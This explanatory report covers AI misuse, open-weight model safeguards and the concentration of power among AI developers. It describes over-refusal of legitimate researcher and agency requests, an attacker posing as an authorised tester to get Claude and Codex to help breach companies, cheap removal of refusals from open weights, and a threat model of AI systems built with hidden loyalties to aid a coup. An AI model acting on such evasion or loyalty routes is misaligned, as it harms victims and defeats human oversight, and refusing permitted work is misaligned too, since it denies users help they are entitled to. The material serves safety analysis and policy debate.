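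Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. The models' stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable was public for only part of the period covered, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

OpenAI's recent reports are largely about propaganda. In October 2026 it banned Russian operators who had set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI saw signs that the operators were linked to an organisation that reportedly took over influence work from the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group.

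The Iranian accounts in the same report belonged to people who posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The first article appeared in July 2025, about fifteen months before OpenAI announced the bans. OpenAI didn't identify who was behind the accounts, so their connection to the Iranian government is uncertain.

Losing ChatGPT probably slowed these campaigns without ending them. According to Antoniuk, much of what the Russian centre published was original research by its unwitting employees, and the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI. The same is true of a Russian operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed in August. It promoted a supposed institute in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think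 tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

Outside evidence suggests that hackers still prefer closed models despite the monitoring. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied records that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, including prompts to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Hackers of all skill levels relied mostly on closed models and easily got past the safeguards, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But a sample of careless hackers is likely to miss those who run open-weight models on their own well-protected machines.

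### Lawful testing or crime

The clearest view of how safeguards perform against an ordinary hacker came from outside the AI companies. A man broke into a server and ran Claude Code and Codex on it to attack other companies. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the hacker's files and gave them to security researchers, who published their analysis in June 2026 as *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (OALABS Research).

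The files contained more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. Claude flagged nine requests as violations of its usage policy and Codex flagged one. The hacker carried on after most of these warnings. At least 99% of the sessions had no warnings.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker, who was not an expert, often gave Claude a vague instruction and left it to find the weak points, write the attack code and collect the data. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name and location, and the researchers concluded that he was a young man in Addis Ababa. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

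Identity checks did not help because he was using Claude through the account of a software developer who built websites with it. A single user on someone else's account is also harder to spot than a state group that sends several requests a second.

The refusals failed because criminals ask a model for much the same help as security testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and explain how they did it. Better training may not solve this problem. The hacker presented his work as authorised testing, and most of his requests were consistent with that. OALABS Research remarked that often the only difference between a test and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. Most of the warnings came when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, which testers have no reason to do.

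Stricter refusals would therefore also stop many legitimate testers. Claude blocked several of the researchers' own requests while they were using it to build a tool for analysing the hacker's logs, and one of them argued against adding more false alarms. He added that the hacker's models were at least a generation old and that less restricted ones, such as Kimi, could probably have done the same work. Newer filters might have stopped more of the hacker's requests, since Anthropic's now block most cybersecurity work by default, but they would also block the testers unless Anthropic knew who they were. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, also concluded from the case that nobody can separate lawful work from crime without knowing the user's intent.

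### Trusted access: Glasswing and Daybreak

Through trusted access, developers try to get that missing knowledge by vetting users before giving them models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic began doing this on a large scale in April 2026 with *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic offered the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

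Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and in June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access as well. Other organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

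Most defenders were not members. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number were 200,000, the roughly 200 members would be one in a thousand. Non-members also benefit, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update. But scanning other organisations' code does little for a hospital whose own software is poorly configured.

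The members found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. In the first month or so, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), shows that few of the flaws had reached the last stage.

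| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

About 9% of the checked findings were false alarms, and more than a third were either false or less serious than the model had estimated. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. That share was bound to rise because many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. 三村 (2026) reports in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* that the number of verified flaws had passed 129,000 by October. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for infrastructure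 and open-source software that month, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* mentioned that some observers suspected Anthropic's caution was partly marketing. Anthropic's early confidentiality terms, which it later relaxed, had made the results harder for outsiders to judge. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the fixes in Firefox and other products are strong evidence that the model's abilities were real.

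OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May. It offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards for general security work and less restricted versions for verified users. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* listed the launch partners as Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Oracle, Akamai, Fortinet and Zscaler. At least the first four also had access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing, so the two programmes strengthened some of the same large security companies. In June more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and the download tool cURL, signed up for OpenAI's help with fixing flaws, according to ITPro.

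In August OpenAI gave some Daybreak members GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model less likely to refuse risky tasks. It also admitted more partners, including IBM and Accenture, which were to use its models to protect their customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Smaller organisations that can pay a security firm can therefore benefit without passing OpenAI's checks themselves.

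OpenAI says it would rather admit as many legitimate defenders as it can verify than "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" (quoted in CyberScoop). But it still reviews each company that applies to become a partner and contacts those whose work it considers a good fit.

Anthropic widened its own programme in October by merging Glasswing with its scheme for verifying security professionals. Until then, only some verified American organisations could use its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.1. The programme now has three tiers, and the higher tiers have fewer restrictions but stricter checks. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware, but only organisations can get access for simulated attacks, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

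Other people can still use a vetted user's account. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days with the stated goal of accessing an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach that model failed, though the group had already stolen working API keys from one AI vendor. Members of Anthropic's lowest tier have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys and switch to a login method that resists phishing.

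## What safeguards remain after weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards left are those trained into the model, and outsiders can cheaply remove its refusals. The safeguard that has held up best in tests is keeping dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This looks promising for biology but much less so for hacking.

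### What a developer gives up

Filters and monitoring are separate programs that run alongside a model on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets neither. A developer can publish a filter with the model, but users can trivially switch it off, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, still recommends publishing filters, which help honest companies prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated attackers.

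Developers also lose the ability to correct mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with the larger GPT OSS model, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

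In theory, a developer could publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has prepared. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, according to Casper and colleagues, but Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

### How easily refusals disappear

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how far nine kinds of modification weakened the refusals trained into 21 open-weight models. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help), and counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model, including five that researchers had specially trained to resist modification, scored above 0.74 after the modification that raised its score most. These models had at most 8 billion weights, but OpenAI also reduced refusals to nearly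 zero in its 120-billion-weight GPT OSS model without making it less capable.

Removing refusals costs very little. Casper and colleagues estimate that even if a model resists thousands of rounds of adjustment, removing its refusals might take only minutes and tens of dollars. Most users don't have to do this themselves, because one person can post a modified model for everyone else. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, counted thousands of models without refusals on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of GPT OSS. Companies can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

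Refusals offer little protection against hacking, even before anyone removes them. The published version of GPT OSS never refused a task in OpenAI's hacking tests. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

### Training a model to resist modification

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. During safety training, they repeatedly modify the model as an attacker might, check how much harmful behaviour returns, and adjust the weights so that less returns next time. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that only harmful requests disrupt its internal processing.

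The developers of such methods often report that their models withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, or small adjustments of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best models last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. One reason may be that developers train against a narrow set of attacks and outsiders try different ones. Models that resist fine-tuning for longer also tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

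"Unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a trained model forget a subject, have similar problems. They tend to hide knowledge without deleting it. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples brought the knowledge back.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Stopping a model from learning something is easier than making it forget. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology related to weapons. Their filter flagged training documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The strictest version discarded all of them. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

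O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics but did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over ten times as much as models protected only by later training could withstand.

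An attacker could easily afford that much computation, since each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost $170 at $5 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get. The collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and it contained only fairly harmless material. The difficulty of getting such text might stop an amateur, but a state weapons programme could pay that much and would already employ experts.

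Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them do worse, as intended, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A person who can find the right paper may not need a model's help to read it, but an agent that searches hundreds of papers could be more useful. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much a large model's lack of knowledge would limit it.

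OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets before training GPT OSS, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. Half of the data may have been enough to learn the subject.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules

A filtered model is also less useful to legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with the dangerous knowledge and another without it, but that would double the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the software company AE Studio, shows how to produce both models from one training run.

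One method adds several small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module after training removes much of what the model learned about virology. The developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted users. With four sensitive subjects, training one modular model took a fifth of the computation needed for five separate filtered models.

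Roland and colleagues tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They measured how well a modified model with 800 million weights predicted text on each subject, then calculated how far through training an ordinary model had reached the same level. The resulting score runs from 0, for no ability in the subject, to 1, for no loss of ability. When every document had a correct subject label, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering.

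The modular model did clearly better than the filtered one when only half the documents had labels, which is more realistic for web text. On the deleted subjects, where a lower score is better, the modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered one 0.85. The filter missed unlabelled virology papers, so the whole filtered model trained on them, whereas in the modular model the virology module probably learned much of their content.

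Even a score of 0.60 shows that the model is far from ignorant, though part of the score probably reflects grammar and general vocabulary, which a small model spends much of its training learning. This may be why removal worked better in larger models. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is 560 times that size. Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues had used 600 times as many. It is unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

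### Why hacking skills are harder to remove

The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the shared part of the model learned from general programming code. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can remove some knowledge of the security literature, but the model might still be able to find a flaw in a program.

Biology may be unusually suited to filtering. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that dangerous biology depends partly on specific laboratory findings, such as protocols and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents. Hacking depends more on reading code closely and keeping track of a long task, skills that also make a model good at programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate hacking ability from programming ability.

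OpenAI's experience with GPT OSS suggests that it would be difficult to keep a model from learning to hack by filtering its training data. Extra training on hacking challenges hardly improved the model, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, used tools poorly and gave up too early on promising approaches. If weak general skills are the main limit on a model's hacking, it will get better at hacking as developers improve those skills, even if they remove every hacking manual from the training data.

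### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Before publishing GPT OSS in August 2025, OpenAI trained private copies of the larger model for misuse, to see what an attacker could make it do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI removed the refusals from one copy, then trained further copies to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

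After the biology training, the model improved on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's tests, it beat the company's closed o3 model on only one, by one point. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

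The hacking training had little effect. The model's score on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Without hints, it failed every simulated network attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

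According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the modified version of GPT OSS had not reached "High" capability. In biology, this level means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as GPT OSS on most biology tests, and OpenAI released the model.

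The test was a big improvement on counting refusals, but it may have underestimated the worst case. OpenAI used fairly simple tools, and its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The test also used 2025 methods, and attackers can apply newer ones to the same weights. Özcan and colleagues objected that OpenAI had judged its own model by its own standards without outside oversight. They also noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without comparable tests.

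Thinking Machines ran a test of this kind on Inkling, whose weights it published in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Thinking Machines claimed only that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of models already available, not that Inkling was harmless.

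### Marginal risk, and how it adds up

Thinking Machines was estimating marginal risk, the added danger that NTIA also assessed in 2024. If R(S) is the expected harm when people have a set S of models and other tools, the marginal risk of publishing a new model m is

R(S with m) − R(S)

A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if attackers already have something just as good, so a weaker model that is much easier to run or modify can add more risk.

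The answer depends on what goes into S. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. In its biology tests, OpenAI compared GPT OSS with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what attackers might get by tricking the public version. If tricking o3 was harder than OpenAI assumed, the comparison made GPT OSS look too safe. But OpenAI gave the rival open-weight models no misuse training, which made GPT OSS look more dangerous by comparison.

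The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a more basic objection, which Tse and colleagues repeat: small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each seems acceptable. Every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases raises expected harm by 5%, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but expected harm rises by 63% in total (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

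The baseline for marginal risk rose quickly in the summer of 2026. Between June and August, Z.ai and Moonshot announced GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each better at hacking than the one before. A developer that published a model as capable as GLM-5.3 that autumn could have reported almost no marginal risk. Open-weight models also help developers build later ones. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of Inkling's training, and a marginal-risk comparison made when Kimi K2.5 came out would have missed that contribution.

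Wallace and colleagues accept the objection and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. An absolute limit would stop the gradual rise in risk only if most developers kept to it. Withholding one company's model changes little if a competitor publishes a similar one the next month. The objection therefore supports common limits, such as the proposed duties before release, more than it supports restraint by one developer. The total risk also depends on defences, which may improve between releases.

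Developers can give defenders some time to prepare by releasing a model in stages. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then offered hosted access more widely, and published the weights last. The delay did not limit what people could do with the weights after they were published.

### What download sites and cloud hosts can still do

After publication, most of the remaining control belongs to the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them for customers. A site such as Hugging Face can ask users to identify themselves, and it can remove modified versions that break its rules. Removal makes these versions harder to find, which may deter casual users.

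The number of models makes the rules hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues report that sites struggle to identify the models that violate their policies. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on use often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again. Researchers can sometimes tell from a modified model's weights which original it came from. This helps sites and investigators trace it, but a determined person can disguise the origin.

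Cloud companies can filter prompts and monitor accounts on the models they run, much as developers of closed models do. A customer who rents a bare server and installs the model is harder to monitor, though the cloud company can still check who is paying. These checks don't apply to a state agency that runs the model on its own servers.

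## What follows when a few companies control the strongest models

A developer that keeps its weights private can enforce its safeguards, but it has power over everyone who needs the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set the prices and rules for their customers, and a fault at any of them can affect all its customers at once. The US government can influence who uses the models, even abroad, by putting pressure on these three companies. Some researchers fear that a few people with exclusive use of much stronger models could seize power. Open-weight models already limit prices by giving customers an alternative, but they don't give more developers the chips and money needed to build the next frontier model.

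### Prices, lock-in and terms of use

Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little. Industries with this cost structure tend towards monopoly, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups*. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions.

Customers can also get locked in. A company that has built its software around one model has to redo some of that work to change supplier. If it paid to fine-tune a closed model, it can't take the tuned version with it, because the developer keeps the weights.

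An open-weight competitor limits what a closed developer can charge. If the open-weight model costs p per task, a customer will pay at most

p + v + s

per task for the closed one, where v is the value of its better results and s is the cost of switching, spread over all the tasks. By CAISI's estimate, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. For a customer who gains $200 from each solved task, that difference is worth $86 per task. For one who gains $1, it is worth 43 cents.

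The limit is therefore tight for routine work and loose for difficult, valuable work. The large price differences between models fit this pattern. AISI's simulated network attack cost about 70 times as much with Anthropic's models as with DeepSeek's. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in July 2026 that businesses kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite complaints.

Developers of closed models also decide what customers may do with them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency with its own copy of an open-weight model could have removed the refusals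 without asking the developer.

### When a supplier fails

Everyone who uses a hosted model depends on one company's servers, and an outage, a break-in or a government order can affect them all. In June 2026, for example, customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks after the US government intervened.

Using several suppliers protects customers best when the suppliers' outages are independent. If three such suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time, all three will be unavailable at once only a millionth of the time (0.01³). But three American companies can become unavailable together, because one government can give them all the same order. Customers who have downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens to its developer.

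Open weights don't prevent every kind of shared failure, however. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness makes it easier for developers to build on the same designs, so their systems may share a flaw. If a published model has the flaw, everyone with a copy has to deal with it separately.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

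When most people use AI through a few companies, a government can change what those people can do with it by pressuring the companies. It can withhold contracts, restrict exports or threaten to use emergency powers. In 2026 the Trump administration did all three to Anthropic, but the company had some bargaining power because the government wanted its models.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The Pentagon accepted those terms at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million.

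That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

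Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon's justification was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this. Anthropic supplies a finished model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. After that, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its two prohibitions existed only in the contract, so it could not enforce them technically.

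The Pentagon therefore already had much of the independence an open-weight model provides, but it still depended on Anthropic for new versions and for permission. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the military called in real time to ask for them. Commanders would understandably object to that arrangement.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

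The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view of the other order, which the Pentagon issued under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April the court declined to suspend that order, weighing a financial loss to one company against judicial interference during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the order by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk.

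At the hearing in May, one of the two judges in the majority called AI "a fundamental black box" and the other worried that Claude was unpredictable, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those concerns apply to every large language model. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other such models but said it lacked trust in Anthropic. If distrust is enough, a government can put similar pressure on any AI supplier that criticises it.

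On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. The full court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but the California ruling bars the government-wide ban and the boycott by military contractors.

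Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the government also needed Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos.

Hegseth argued that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that a company with a veto over military operations would take that decision from them. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and was only refusing to supply a product for work it considered unsafe. Both arguments have merit, but if the Pentagon wins, a few officials will decide how the military uses the strongest models, and if Anthropic wins, its executives will share in that decision. Congress could instead set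 limits that apply to every supplier.

### How a small group might seize power

Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to help. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle.

A head of state could seize power with military robots trained to obey him personally. He might get them trained this way by invoking his authority as commander-in-chief during a crisis. He would not need to control the whole army, since 60 soldiers were enough to overthrow the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

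Once AI systems had replaced most of an AI company's researchers, the head of the company could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones, and the military could eventually buy systems that would obey him. A few people with exclusive use of a model far better at hacking than any other could instead take over military systems that someone else had built.

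Such a plan would be much harder if rivals had equally capable models. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer groups to have access to the strongest models, because frontier training keeps getting more expensive and governments may merge companies' projects for security. Executives might also keep their company's strongest models to themselves. Outsiders might not know how capable those models were, since no rule in 2025 required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

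A company's lead matters more when progress is faster. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as the previous three years. That would be nine times the recent pace, so a three-month lead would equal 27 months of recent progress. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by about three months and are nearly as good, but at nine times the pace the same lag could give one company an overwhelming advantage.

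It is hard to say how likely any of this is. A coup would require armed forces to rely on AI without adequate checks, and a hidden loyalty would have to go undetected in the military's tests. Methods for detecting such loyalties may improve as fast as methods for creating them. Still, access is already unequal, since developers keep stronger models to themselves for a time and give some of them only to selected users.

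Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors, safety institutes and different branches of government, who would watch one another, rather than publishing every dangerous model. The risk of a coup is greatest when only one group has access, but giving everyone access also helps terrorists and hostile states. Under their proposal, hacking tools would go first to people who protect critical systems, as Mythos Preview did.

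Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, and want contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous uses. Anthropic's two prohibitions were a partial veto of this kind, which the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would have removed. But a company's veto gives only partial protection, because Davidson and colleagues consider AI executives among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

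Bostrom explains why wider access may create other dangers. He was writing mainly about publishing research and code, but much of his reasoning also applies to weights. He agreed that openness makes a small group less likely to control the future, but argued that it also brings competitors closer together, so the leader has less time for safety work. For example, a developer that needs six months to make a very powerful system safe can pause to do that work if it has a one-year lead, but if its lead is only one month, a less careful rival will overtake it before it finishes.

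Bostrom also worried about technologies that make attack much easier than defence, because the more groups have one, the more likely it is that one of them will use it. He thought openness would help outside researchers find safety problems, and he favoured letting outsiders supervise a developer's plans and contribute to its safety work without receiving all its technical secrets. Davidson and colleagues' proposal similarly gives outsiders a check on the developer without giving everyone the model.

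### The open letter of July 2026

Most of the public argument is about more immediate matters, such as whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published a letter urging it not to (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, when Willison (2026) summarised the debate in *Open letters about AI development*, and later had about 270. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign.

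Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes an economic case and a safety case for open weights. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They ask the government to help researchers and start-ups get computing power, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

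They acknowledge that a developer cannot control its weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow laws against unlawful copying from closed models.

The economic case for open weights is strong. The safety case is less convincing, partly because it relies on a comparison with open-source software. A programmer can read source code, find a mistake and send a correction to every user, but nobody can read a model's weights this way, and existing copies don't update themselves. Outsiders can still run tests on a published model that its developer might not allow on a hosted one. Defenders also benefit from a model without strict filters, as the break-in at Hugging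 Face showed.

Most signatories had a commercial reason to support the letter. Bostrom observed that a company can profit when it or a rival gives something away, if the company sells something people need alongside it. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and many of the start-ups that signed would otherwise pay closed developers. Google and OpenAI risked little, because the letter doesn't ask anyone to publish their strongest models. Both also have smaller open-weight models under permissive licences, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, and restrictions might have affected those models.

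Anthropic had the opposite incentive. It sells only closed models. It reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Strong free models could force it to lower its prices and could reduce its value, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to ban them.

### What open weights leave concentrated

Few organisations can afford to train a model better than the published ones, which anyone can copy. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that each year the cost of training a frontier model grows 2.5 times, while the computation needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls to a third. If both trends lasted three years, the best new model would cost about 16 times as much to train as today's best, but matching today's best would take only a twenty-seventh of the computation it takes now. Other developers could then keep matching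 older models, but only a few organisations could afford to train the strongest new ones.

Equal access to weights also doesn't give people equal power. Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same software, those with the most computing power have the advantage. A state agency with a hundred servers can run a hundred times as many agents as a university group with one. Most of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States. Publishing weights therefore lets more people use AI than it lets use AI on a large scale.

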